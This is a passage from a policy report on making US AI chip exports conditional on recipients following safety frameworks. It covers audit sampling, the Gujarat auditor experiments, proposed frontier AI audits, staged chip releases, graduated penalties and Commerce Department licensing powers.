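| Both, if independent | 86% | 16% | 84% |
| Two unannounced record checks, if independent | 81% | 4% | 95% |

The last two rows assume that passing one check makes a company no more likely to pass the other, which is often false. A company that forges its records well enough to fool one auditor will probably fool a second auditor who reads the same records. If every company got the same result both times, the second check would add nothing and the probability would stay at 82%. If 70% of the paper compliers that passed the first check also passed the second, the probability would rise only to 85%. The exporter therefore gains more from checks that a company would have to cheat on in different ways, such as comparing signed approvals with computing bills and with what engineers remember.

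The probability after a check also depends on the starting estimate. If the exporter believed that only one recipient in five had real practice, a passed record check would raise the probability to 53%. If it started from even odds, about one in nine companies that failed the check would still have real practice, so the exporter should investigate further before penalising any of them.

All these pass rates are assumptions. An exporter can roughly estimate how many companies that comply only on paper would pass a check by asking how long a few capable employees would need to prepare everything the check requires. If two weeks would be enough, most of these companies would pass. The exporter should make this estimate separately for each important commitment, because a company may take biological risks seriously and neglect the security of its model weights.

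### Signs of real practice

The best evidence is a decision in which the company lost money or time by following the framework. The auditor can list every launch in the past year with its planned and actual dates, and ask what caused each delay. OpenAI's slowdown of Astra, for example, should have left messages, revised schedules and a change in the use of computing power. The auditor would also check whether people cited the framework when they made the decision, or delayed the launch for another reason.

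If none of a company's models has come near a threshold, the auditor has to look for smaller sacrifices the company has made to follow its framework. Scheduling only eight days before a launch for tests that take three weeks suggests that nobody expects the results to affect the launch.

Budgets and job descriptions show who could stop a release. The auditor can compare the money and computing power approved for safety tests with what the testers received, and check whether the posts mentioned in the framework are filled. An executive may have the formal right to block a launch but report to someone whose bonus depends on it. Stelling and colleagues found that published frameworks often left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Only Anthropic described a similar post in detail.

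Records made at the time are much better evidence than later summaries. The auditor can check whether testers finished a capability report before executives approved the release, or whether someone created a year's worth of reports in the week before the audit. Dates inside a document are easy to change, so the auditor should compare them with emails, version histories and invoices from other companies.

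Interviews help show whether staff use the framework. The auditor might separately ask an engineer, a product manager and a safety lead to describe the last launch and say who could have stopped it. If their accounts match one another and the framework, that is good evidence that staff use it, especially if the auditor chose the interviewees that morning. The questions should be about what employees did, because those who can't quote the framework may still follow it.

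Finally, the auditor should look for objections that managers overruled. People sometimes disagree about difficult safety decisions, so a complete absence of recorded objections suggests that staff don't raise them or that nobody writes them down. Overruling an objection isn't in itself a violation, but the auditor needs to know who answered it, what reasons they gave, and whether the person who objected still has the same job.

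*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sorts the available evidence into four tiers. Structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, show how a company intends to govern itself. Procedural sources include internal reports and approval emails. Operational sources include interviews, meetings the reviewer attends, and walkthroughs in which the reviewer follows a task from start to finish. Technical sources include system logs and test results. Structural sources are easy to collect and reveal few secrets, but Homewood and colleagues warn that they give limited assurance of actual compliance.

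They also explain how a reviewer could turn a framework into a list of controls, which are specific measures that someone can confirm exist. In one example, the objective is to keep a safety case accurate after a model's release. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough.) The controls include naming two employees to monitor the safety case, reviewing threats every quarter and meeting after each release. The reviewer then tests a random sample of the controls.

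Specific controls make a vague commitment easier to check, but some are much easier to fake than others. A company can name two monitors in an afternoon, but to show that it reviewed threats every quarter, it would need four sets of notes and, ideally, an example of something it changed as a result.

### How many records to check

A framework may require hundreds of routine records, such as test logs and signed approvals, and the auditor can check a random sample of them. If 10% of the required records are missing, a sample of 29 has about a 95% chance of including at least one missing record (1 − 0.9²⁹). If only 1% are missing, that chance falls to about 25%, and the auditor would need to check about 300 records to reach 95%.

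Failing a company for a single gap would be a mistake, because a careful company that loses 2% of its records has a 44% chance of at least one gap in a sample of 29. If the auditor fails only companies with three or more gaps, the careful company passes about 98% of the time, and a company missing 30% of its records passes less than 1% of the time. But a company missing 10% still passes about 43% of the time, so an exporter that needs to distinguish a 2% loss rate from a 10% one needs a larger sample.

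The auditor must draw the sample from a list of the records that ought to exist. If the auditor samples from the company's list of the records it has, the audit will not detect records that were never made. The auditor can build the list of expected records from computing logs and release dates. For example, every training run above a certain size should have led to a dangerous-capability evaluation, and every release should have a signed approval.

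Random sampling is a poor way to examine rare, important decisions. If one of 300 records documents the decision to release a model that had crossed a threshold, a random sample of 29 has only about a 10% chance of including it. The auditor should read every decision of that kind and sample the rest.

### The Gujarat experiments

A good audit method is of little use if the auditor has a reason to misreport the results. The strongest evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, many of its plants with high pollution potential have had to hire and pay an outside auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the state regulator. The rules looked strict because auditors needed certification, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

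Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 of these plants. They left about half under the usual system and changed four things for the others:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) per audit in the first year.
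- Independent engineers made unannounced repeat measurements of a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

The usual system was largely corrupt. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than it would normally cost to take and analyse all the samples, so some auditors had probably not taken them. For particulates, an air pollutant, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, while repeat measurements showed 59% were above it. Auditors reported readings just under the limit for 73% of plants, where a reading shows compliance without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, about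 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report a reading falsely as compliant. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors joining the scheme.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few very dirty plants under the usual system account for part of the difference. The estimate falls to 0.11 when Duflo and colleagues cap the top 1% of readings, though they give good reasons to think those readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report.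 The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where emissions were more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% where they were less than one and a half times it.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped, but the researchers had not randomised that change separately. They also thought some of the changes would do little alone. Without repeat measurements, for example, auditors could have taken the higher pay and kept inventing their readings.

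The same four researchers found a much smaller effect when they increased the number of inspections. They doubled the inspection rate for a group of plants and assigned the extra visits at random (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). Compliance rose only slightly, which they attribute to random visits finding fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose. When the regulator decided where to go, it inspected half the plants less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. In the researchers' model, the regulator's chosen inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

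The two results are compatible. The audit experiment made information about every plant more reliable, including those facing severe penalties. The inspection experiment mostly added visits to plants whose violations were too small for the regulator to punish heavily. An exporter should therefore put more effort into making audits honest than into making them frequent. It still needs some random checks so that no recipient can predict what the auditor will examine. But most additional work should go where there is already reason for concern, such as a model that scored just below a threshold.

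An exporter could copy most of the 2013 design by charging every recipient an audit fee, assigning the auditors itself and sending a second team to repeat a fifth of the work. Repeat checks would be harder to interpret than they are for a plant's emissions, which an engineer can measure again ten days later, because two honest auditors may read the same meeting notes differently. Repeat checks and paying auditors for accuracy would therefore work best for plain facts, such as whether a record exists and when someone signed it.

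### Audits of frontier AI companies

Research on auditing AI companies in this way is recent and consists mainly of proposals. When Homewood and colleagues wrote in May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had committed to outside reviews of whether they followed their frameworks, but there seemed to be no practical guidance on conducting one. Their suggestions range from a minimal review, which uses only structural sources and delays no launches, to a comprehensive review every 12 months, which uses all four tiers of evidence. The minimal review would be little better for an exporter than the document review in the worked example.

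*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance, based on how much an auditor can verify without relying on the company's word. A level 1 audit usually takes a few weeks and focuses on one AI system. At level 2, auditors spend months in the company. They read decision records and logs of concerns staff raised, compare interviews with written policy, and repeat a sample of the company's evaluations. Level 3 is continuous oversight over several years, with authority to examine anything. Level 4 is meant to detect active deception.

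Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They considered levels 3 and 4 technically and organisationally infeasible in January 2026. They also warn that audits at levels 1 and 2 are better at finding mistakes than deliberate fraud. This is a serious limit, but many companies that comply only on paper will not have done the work, and a level 2 audit has a good chance of finding that the records are missing. To pass, such a company would have to forge records consistently across several departments, and many employees would know about it.

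An audit can also be correct but cover the wrong model. Brundage and colleagues describe an auditor who confirms that a company's main product is well controlled but misses a riskier internal model with broader permissions. The Hugging Face attack, for example, came mainly from an unreleased research model. The auditor should therefore start with a full list of the company's models and check it against computing records.

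The need for secrecy limits these audits. Homewood and colleagues cite research that found 247 security incidents caused by outside parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest that reviewers read sensitive files in a secure room and that the company log every file the reviewers open. This protects secrets, but the company can also see from the log what the auditor suspects. The exporter would see only the auditor's conclusions, but could send a second team to reread a sample of the files in the same room.

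Staff may also withhold information from the auditor because they fear retaliation or stand to gain from a successful launch. The company's lawyers may worry that an audit will show the company knew of a danger and did nothing, which could help prove negligence in court. Homewood and colleagues suggest private interviews and anonymous reporting, but warn that staff who expect someone to read their messages may move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no record.

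Few people can do these audits well. Homewood and colleagues rate the large accounting firms highly for experience with compliance reviews but poorly for knowledge of frontier AI. They give organisations that evaluate AI models the opposite ratings, and suggest combining the two. Even so, assigning auditors at random would be less effective than in Gujarat, where dozens of audit firms took part. If only four teams were qualified, each would expect to audit the same company again soon and might hesitate to offend it.

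Companies will also prepare for audits. Homewood and colleagues advise them to save money by first carrying out an internal review and fixing any problems they find. That is sensible for a company that wants to improve, but the auditor may then see only the repaired version. An exporter could require the company to hand over the internal review as well, and ask for records from before it knew the audit was coming. Audits in Gujarat had the same weakness, because plants knew the dates and could run their boilers more gently during the visits.

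Preparing for an audit isn't always a problem. Homewood and colleagues cite research showing that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. If the audit could come in any week and cover any of the past 12 months, a company would find it hard to prepare except by keeping its records up to date. It could still keep those records without letting the framework influence a launch, so the auditor would have to give most weight to the few decisions where following the framework was expensive.

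## Releasing chips in stages and responding to violations

A recipient has a reason to correct a violation found in an audit only if it still wants something the exporter controls. A company waiting for 35,000 chips to fill a half-built data centre will usually accept one more inspection. Once the chips are running, the exporter has much less to bargain with, even though the company has not yet built most of the models the framework is meant to govern.

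### What the exporter can still withhold

The exporter can keep some leverage by dividing the allocation into tranches and releasing each one only after checking what the recipient has done since the last. The first tranche should be small. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 10,000 chips could finish a frontier training run in about 116 days, possibly before anyone had seen the company follow its framework. With 2,000 chips, the same run would take about 19 months, which leaves time for one or two audits. But a company with so few chips may have no model near a threshold, so the early tranches would mostly test whether it keeps records and reports on time.

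If the exporter releases the last tranche in March and the recipient launches its most capable model in June, the best evidence of whether the recipient follows its framework will arrive when the exporter has no chips left to withhold. Tying every tranche to a launch would solve this, but data centres are hard to finance without knowing when the chips will arrive. A reasonable compromise is to fix most of the delivery dates and hold back perhaps a quarter of the chips until the recipient has taken one frontier model through its framework.

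After the last delivery, the exporter can still withhold replacement parts, although a recipient that expects this can stockpile them. The exporter can cut off software support faster. When the United States lifted its curbs on chip-design software in July 2025, the supplier Synopsys expected to restore access and support for Chinese customers within three business days, according to the Oman Observer's *US lifts curbs for chip design software*. But an exporter should keep providing security updates, because models are easier to steal from an unpatched data centre.

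Newer chips are probably the exporter's best leverage. A developer that wants to stay near the frontier has to keep buying, so no tranche is its last as long as American chips keep improving and it expects permission to buy them.

The exporter can't simply switch off chips it has sold. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) note that Nvidia's location software can indicate which country certain chips are in but can't disable them. Cloud providers can, in principle, revoke a customer's access in real time. An exporter could therefore start an unfamiliar recipient on rented computing power and sell it chips later.

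### When following the framework pays

A recipient that cares only about money is better off following its framework in practice when doing so costs less than the chance of being caught multiplied by the loss if caught. Suppose following the framework costs $50 million a year, the exporter has a 30% chance of detecting a recipient that complies only on paper, and the recipient would then lose a next tranche worth $500 million to it. The expected loss from complying only on paper is $150 million, so the recipient is better off following the framework. After the last tranche, if the only penalty is a $1 million fine, the expected loss falls to $0.3 million, far less than the $50 million cost of following the framework.

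"Worth" here means what the recipient would gain from the tranche, minus the price of the chips and what it could earn with the next best alternative. The result depends heavily on that alternative and on whether the recipient believes the threat.

| Situation | Average loss if caught | Expected loss at 30% detection | Does real practice pay at $50 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exporter always withholds the next tranche | $500 million | $150 million | Yes |
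| Exporter withholds it one time in four | $125 million | $37.5 million | No |
| Recipient can replace 70% of its value elsewhere | $150 million | $45 million | No |
| No tranches left, $1 million fine | $1 million | $0.3 million | No |
| No tranches left, $250 million fine | $250 million | $75 million | Yes |

The last row is plausible. In June 2026 the German company Bosch agreed to pay $36 million, about half the value of the goods, for roughly $72 million of unlicensed shipments to Huawei and its affiliates (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) reports that penalties are rising and that pending bills could raise them further. But Bosch shipped the goods. A recipient with no business in the United States might refuse to pay, and the exporter would again have to rely on withholding chips.

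The cost of actually following the framework also varies. If it meant holding back a major model at a cost of $300 million, an expected loss of $150 million would not be enough to deter a violation. The exporter could put two tranches at stake, but that would only raise the expected loss to $300 million, equal to the cost of complying. It would do better to examine major model launches closely. If it had a 70% chance of detecting a violation, the expected loss would be $350 million with one tranche at stake.

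Companies also have less incentive to follow their frameworks if they can lose chips despite doing so. Suppose a company that follows its framework still has a 10% chance of losing the tranche because of an auditor's error or a dispute between two governments. Following the framework then lowers its risk by only 20 percentage points, and the benefit falls from $150 million to $100 million.

### Matching the response to the violation

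If revocation were the only penalty in the licence, the exporter would almost never use it, and recipients would know that. Equal penalties for all violations would also encourage cover-ups, because a company that had missed a deadline would face no further penalty for backdating the document. Graduated penalties are easier to carry out and give the company a reason not to follow a smaller violation with a larger one.

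| Failure | Response | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| A capability report arrives two weeks late | Correction plan, no effect on chips | When the company delivers the report and fixes the cause |
| An audit sample has too many missing records | Closer checks, with a larger sample at the recipient's expense | After two clean audits |
| The company releases a model before finishing a required evaluation | Delayed tranche | When outsiders have run the evaluation |
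| The company releases a model above a threshold without the promised safeguards | Suspension of all undelivered chips and any rented computing power | When testers confirm that the safeguards work |
| Managers conceal an incident or forge records | Revocation, and no new licence for perhaps three years | When the company reapplies under new controls |

A repeated failure should move the company down the table, since a third late report in a year probably isn't an accident. An incident that the company reports on time belongs in the first row at most, unless it reveals one of the other failures.

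Delaying a shipment of chips is a fairly weak penalty. If a $500 million tranche earns its value evenly over four years and a three-month delay loses that time, the delay costs the recipient about $31 million. If the chance of detection is 30%, the expected loss is roughly $9 million. That may deter a team from skipping a $2 million evaluation, but it wouldn't persuade a company to spend $50 million a year on following its framework. To deter sustained neglect, the exporter has to be willing to suspend the licence.

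The Bureau of Industry and Security already uses milder steps for sellers. JD Supra's *BIS Issues Important Policy Changes* describes a policy of answering minor self-reported infractions within 60 days with a warning letter or a no-action letter. Some settlements carry no fine but include a suspended denial order, which bans the company from exporting only if it fails to meet conditions such as training its staff. An exporter could adapt this for recipients by announcing a revocation and suspending it for six months while the recipient repairs its safeguards.

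The recipient should also have a chance to respond before it loses a tranche. American rules give a licence applicant 20 days to respond when the Bureau intends to refuse. Promising recipients the same before any step short of an emergency suspension would put little burden on the exporter and would help it catch some of its own mistakes.

### What American rules allow

Under its *Part 750*, the Bureau of Industry and Security can change or cancel an existing licence without notice. It can also stop a shipment in transit and order the carrier to return or unload it at any port of call. The Bureau doesn't need to prove a violation. A 2011 amendment, explained in its *Export Administration Regulations*, clarified that it may revoke a licence to prevent transactions in which the United States later acquires an interest, including a foreign policy interest. The eCFR's *§ 764.6 Protective administrative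 measures* also provides for temporary denial orders, which bar a named company from American exports for a limited period.

If anyone makes a false or misleading statement, or conceals a material fact, in connection with a licence application, the licence is void from the day the Bureau issued it, and any shipments made under it were unlicensed. This could happen if a recipient invented evaluation results to support an application, but might not if it made an honest promise and later broke it. The exporter should therefore require a separate application for each tranche, containing statements about what the recipient has already done.

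The ordinary licensing rules make staged release practical. Each chip licence states a maximum quantity and value. Licences generally last four years, but the Bureau can specify a shorter period. It could license 5,000 chips for a year and require a new application for the rest.

If the Bureau later lets companies export the same chips without a licence, one provision frees foreign recipients from the conditions they accepted, including any duty to publish a safety framework. This could easily happen as chips age and the government relaxes its controls. An exporter that wants the framework duty to continue after that would need a separate agreement with the recipient or its government.

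It is hard to say how often the Bureau of Industry and Security has revoked licences. The Bureau's *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls* (2024) covers 3,934 applications involving Chinese companies on the Entity List between 2018 and 2023. It gives a single total of 1,293 for applications denied, revoked or returned without action, so the number of revocations could be from a handful to several hundred. It also mentions eight revocations of licences involving Huawei in the first half of 2024.

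Suspensions in 2025 were faster and more visible, but they concerned trade rather than any recipient's conduct. The US government suspended GE Aerospace's licences to sell engines to a Chinese aircraft maker in response to China's controls on rare earths, then restored them in July, according to Sun in TMTPost, citing Reuters. It restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April and by July had assured the company it would receive licences, according to S&P Global. In the autumn, the Bureau suspended a rule on affiliates of listed companies less than two months after issuing it, again because of trade talks, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls*.

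These cases show that the government can cut off supply quickly and will forgo some sales to do so. However, the Chinese buyers lost and regained their supplies without changing their behaviour. A recipient that expects the next trade dispute to decide its licence has less reason to spend money on safeguards, just as it does when auditors make mistakes.

### Whether the exporter would carry out the threat

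Withholding chips also hurts the exporter. In announcing its November 2026 rule on rented computing power, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the United States was committed to promoting the global adoption of American technology. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* describes a 25% tariff on certain chips that pass through the United States on their way to foreign buyers, so refusing a $1 billion order of such chips would cost the Treasury $250 million and the chipmaker the sale. If the recipient had promised to invest in American data centres in return for its allocation, the government could lose that investment too.

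The present administration is also unlikely to enforce detailed safety conditions. When it abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it complained that the rule would have burdened companies with new requirements and treated friendly countries as second-tier. It does not object to harsh enforcement against companies that break export law. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, his testimony to Congress as the Bureau's head, called the penalties such companies faced in earlier years "anemic" and said that officials had been rubber-stamping licences. But a framework condition would add the kind of paperwork that the administration objected to in the Diffusion Rule.

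Officials have been lenient even about chips that companies should not have had. Commerce Department guidance lets firms that bought controlled chips without a licence keep running them until further notice, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank (FDD, 2026). The November rule was firmer, but data centres that missed its deadline risked only limits on future exports. That penalty, again, works only on companies that want more chips.

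The Bureau is also short of experienced staff. It has lost 101 employees (19%) since 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth of its licensing*, and Kessler insists on examining nearly every application himself. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports that the Bureau is processing about 25% fewer licences and that approvals have been taking several months.

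The administration requested $450 million and 1,077 positions for the Bureau in the 2027 budget, a 91.5% increase in funding, according to Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides*. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* reports that the new posts would include 290 enforcement agents and 38 specialised engineers. The engineers would help with licence decisions and testify in criminal cases. Even full funding would leave most of that gap, because agents who trace smuggled chips can't judge whether a company tested a model properly.

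This work would need fairly few people. METR's assessment of research progress at Anthropic took one person about half a year, so asking one comparable question of each of 20 recipients would take about ten people working for a year. The Bureau could find ten posts among a thousand, but it might struggle to fill them with people who have the right skills.

An exporter can make its threat to withhold chips more credible by holding each tranche until an independent auditor confirms that the recipient has met its conditions. The recipient then has to produce the evidence. If tranches shipped by default, an official who wanted to stop one would have to confront the recipient, the chipmaker and probably a foreign government. The danger of holding chips by default is that slow reviews would delay shipments to compliant recipients as well as violators. The exporter should therefore commit to deciding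 within, say, 30 days of a complete audit, and should not adopt this default until it has the staff to meet that deadline.

### Whether the recipient could go elsewhere

Huawei is the most obvious alternative supplier. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the American licensing policy of January 2026 could let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million of Nvidia's H200 chips. That is more than twice the number of comparable chips they expected Chinese factories to make that year. They add that the H200 generally keeps an advantage in software, networking large clusters and performance per watt.

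American approvals have been on a similar scale. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), records released by a House committee list licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026. The entries are marked "Approved, not shipped". If the Bureau revoked all these licences, a year of Chinese production at the expected rate could replace little more than half of the chips, even if no other customer wanted the Chinese ones. Some of the approved chips may be weaker than the H200, which would make them easier to replace.

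This is good evidence that the largest allocations are hard to replace. A company outside China would probably have even more trouble, because it would be competing with Chinese developers for Huawei's limited output. The negotiations over G42 suggest the same. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) recounts that Washington took months to help broker the deal between Microsoft and G42, and the delays frustrated both the company and the Emiratis. They still kept waiting for American licences. A buyer that wants only 1,000 chips has many more options.

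A shortage of substitutes doesn't give Washington leverage over a buyer whose own government limits its purchases. Tang and Tran cite reports that Beijing approves some imports only if the buyer also purchases Chinese chips, under a "70:30" ratio. They warn that each additional condition gives China more reason to build a domestic supply, which would shorten the time during which American conditions have any effect.

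For most companies, renting is the easier way to get around a suspension. A recipient that loses its next tranche could lease the same American chips from a data centre in another country, unless the operator's licence obliges it to refuse such tenants. The recipient could also split the work among several operators to avoid notice. Members of Tang and Tran's working group thought detecting this might require monitoring thresholds ten times lower, which could bring harmless customers under scrutiny. An exporter could instead give every licensed operator the names of suspended recipients, which requires no monitoring of workloads.

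Companies can also download a capable model instead of training one. This may give a bank or telephone company that wanted chips to build its own assistant most of what a tranche would have provided, since running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one at the frontier. Downloading is much less useful to companies that hope to sell the best model on the market, which are the main target of a framework condition. However, a recipient can remove safeguards from a downloaded model with modest computing power, so pushing a company to download one could leave it with a less safe model than the one it would have built.

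### Conditions that American companies escape

American developers need no licence for chips they use in the United States, and the November 2026 rule extends some of this advantage abroad. Its new licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries exempts companies with American headquarters or an American parent. If the Bureau made a published safety framework a condition of these licences, the condition would apply to Malaysian developers but not to American developers operating in Malaysia.

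The penalties would also differ. An American company that ignored its framework would risk a penalty of up to $1 million per violation under SB 53, while a foreign recipient could lose a tranche of chips worth $500 million for the same conduct. A foreign government could reasonably call this protectionism. It could also point out that OpenAI decided for itself what its framework meant when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause without losing access to chips.

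Such complaints can be damaging. The Carnegie Endowment notes that India and Israel objected when the AI Diffusion Rule left them out of the most favoured group of countries. It also warned that much harsher restrictions on allies could lead Japan and the Netherlands to stop cooperating on controls over chipmaking equipment. Those controls help keep Huawei's output low, so a dispute over safety conditions could eventually ease the chip shortage that gives buyers a reason to accept those conditions.

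The standard itself would also become less effective. If foreign companies come to see safety frameworks as an American trade barrier, they will have their lawyers write the frameworks without their engineers, which leads to compliance only on paper. Their governments may also write rival standards that their own companies can meet more easily.

There is a case for treating foreign and American developers somewhat differently. The US government can use courts, subpoenas and emergency orders against American developers, as it did when the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend Fable 5, while an exporter has few other ways to influence a company in Abu Dhabi or Seoul. This justifies using chips to enforce the standard abroad, but not setting a stricter standard there. The exporter could require no more of foreign recipients than American law requires of developers at home, and accept compliance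 with an equivalent foreign law or the EU code as sufficient. That would currently mean duties close to those in SB 53, because Congress has not enacted a stricter national rule. Under this approach, an administration that wanted foreign companies to accept outside audits and testable thresholds would first have to persuade Congress to impose them on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.
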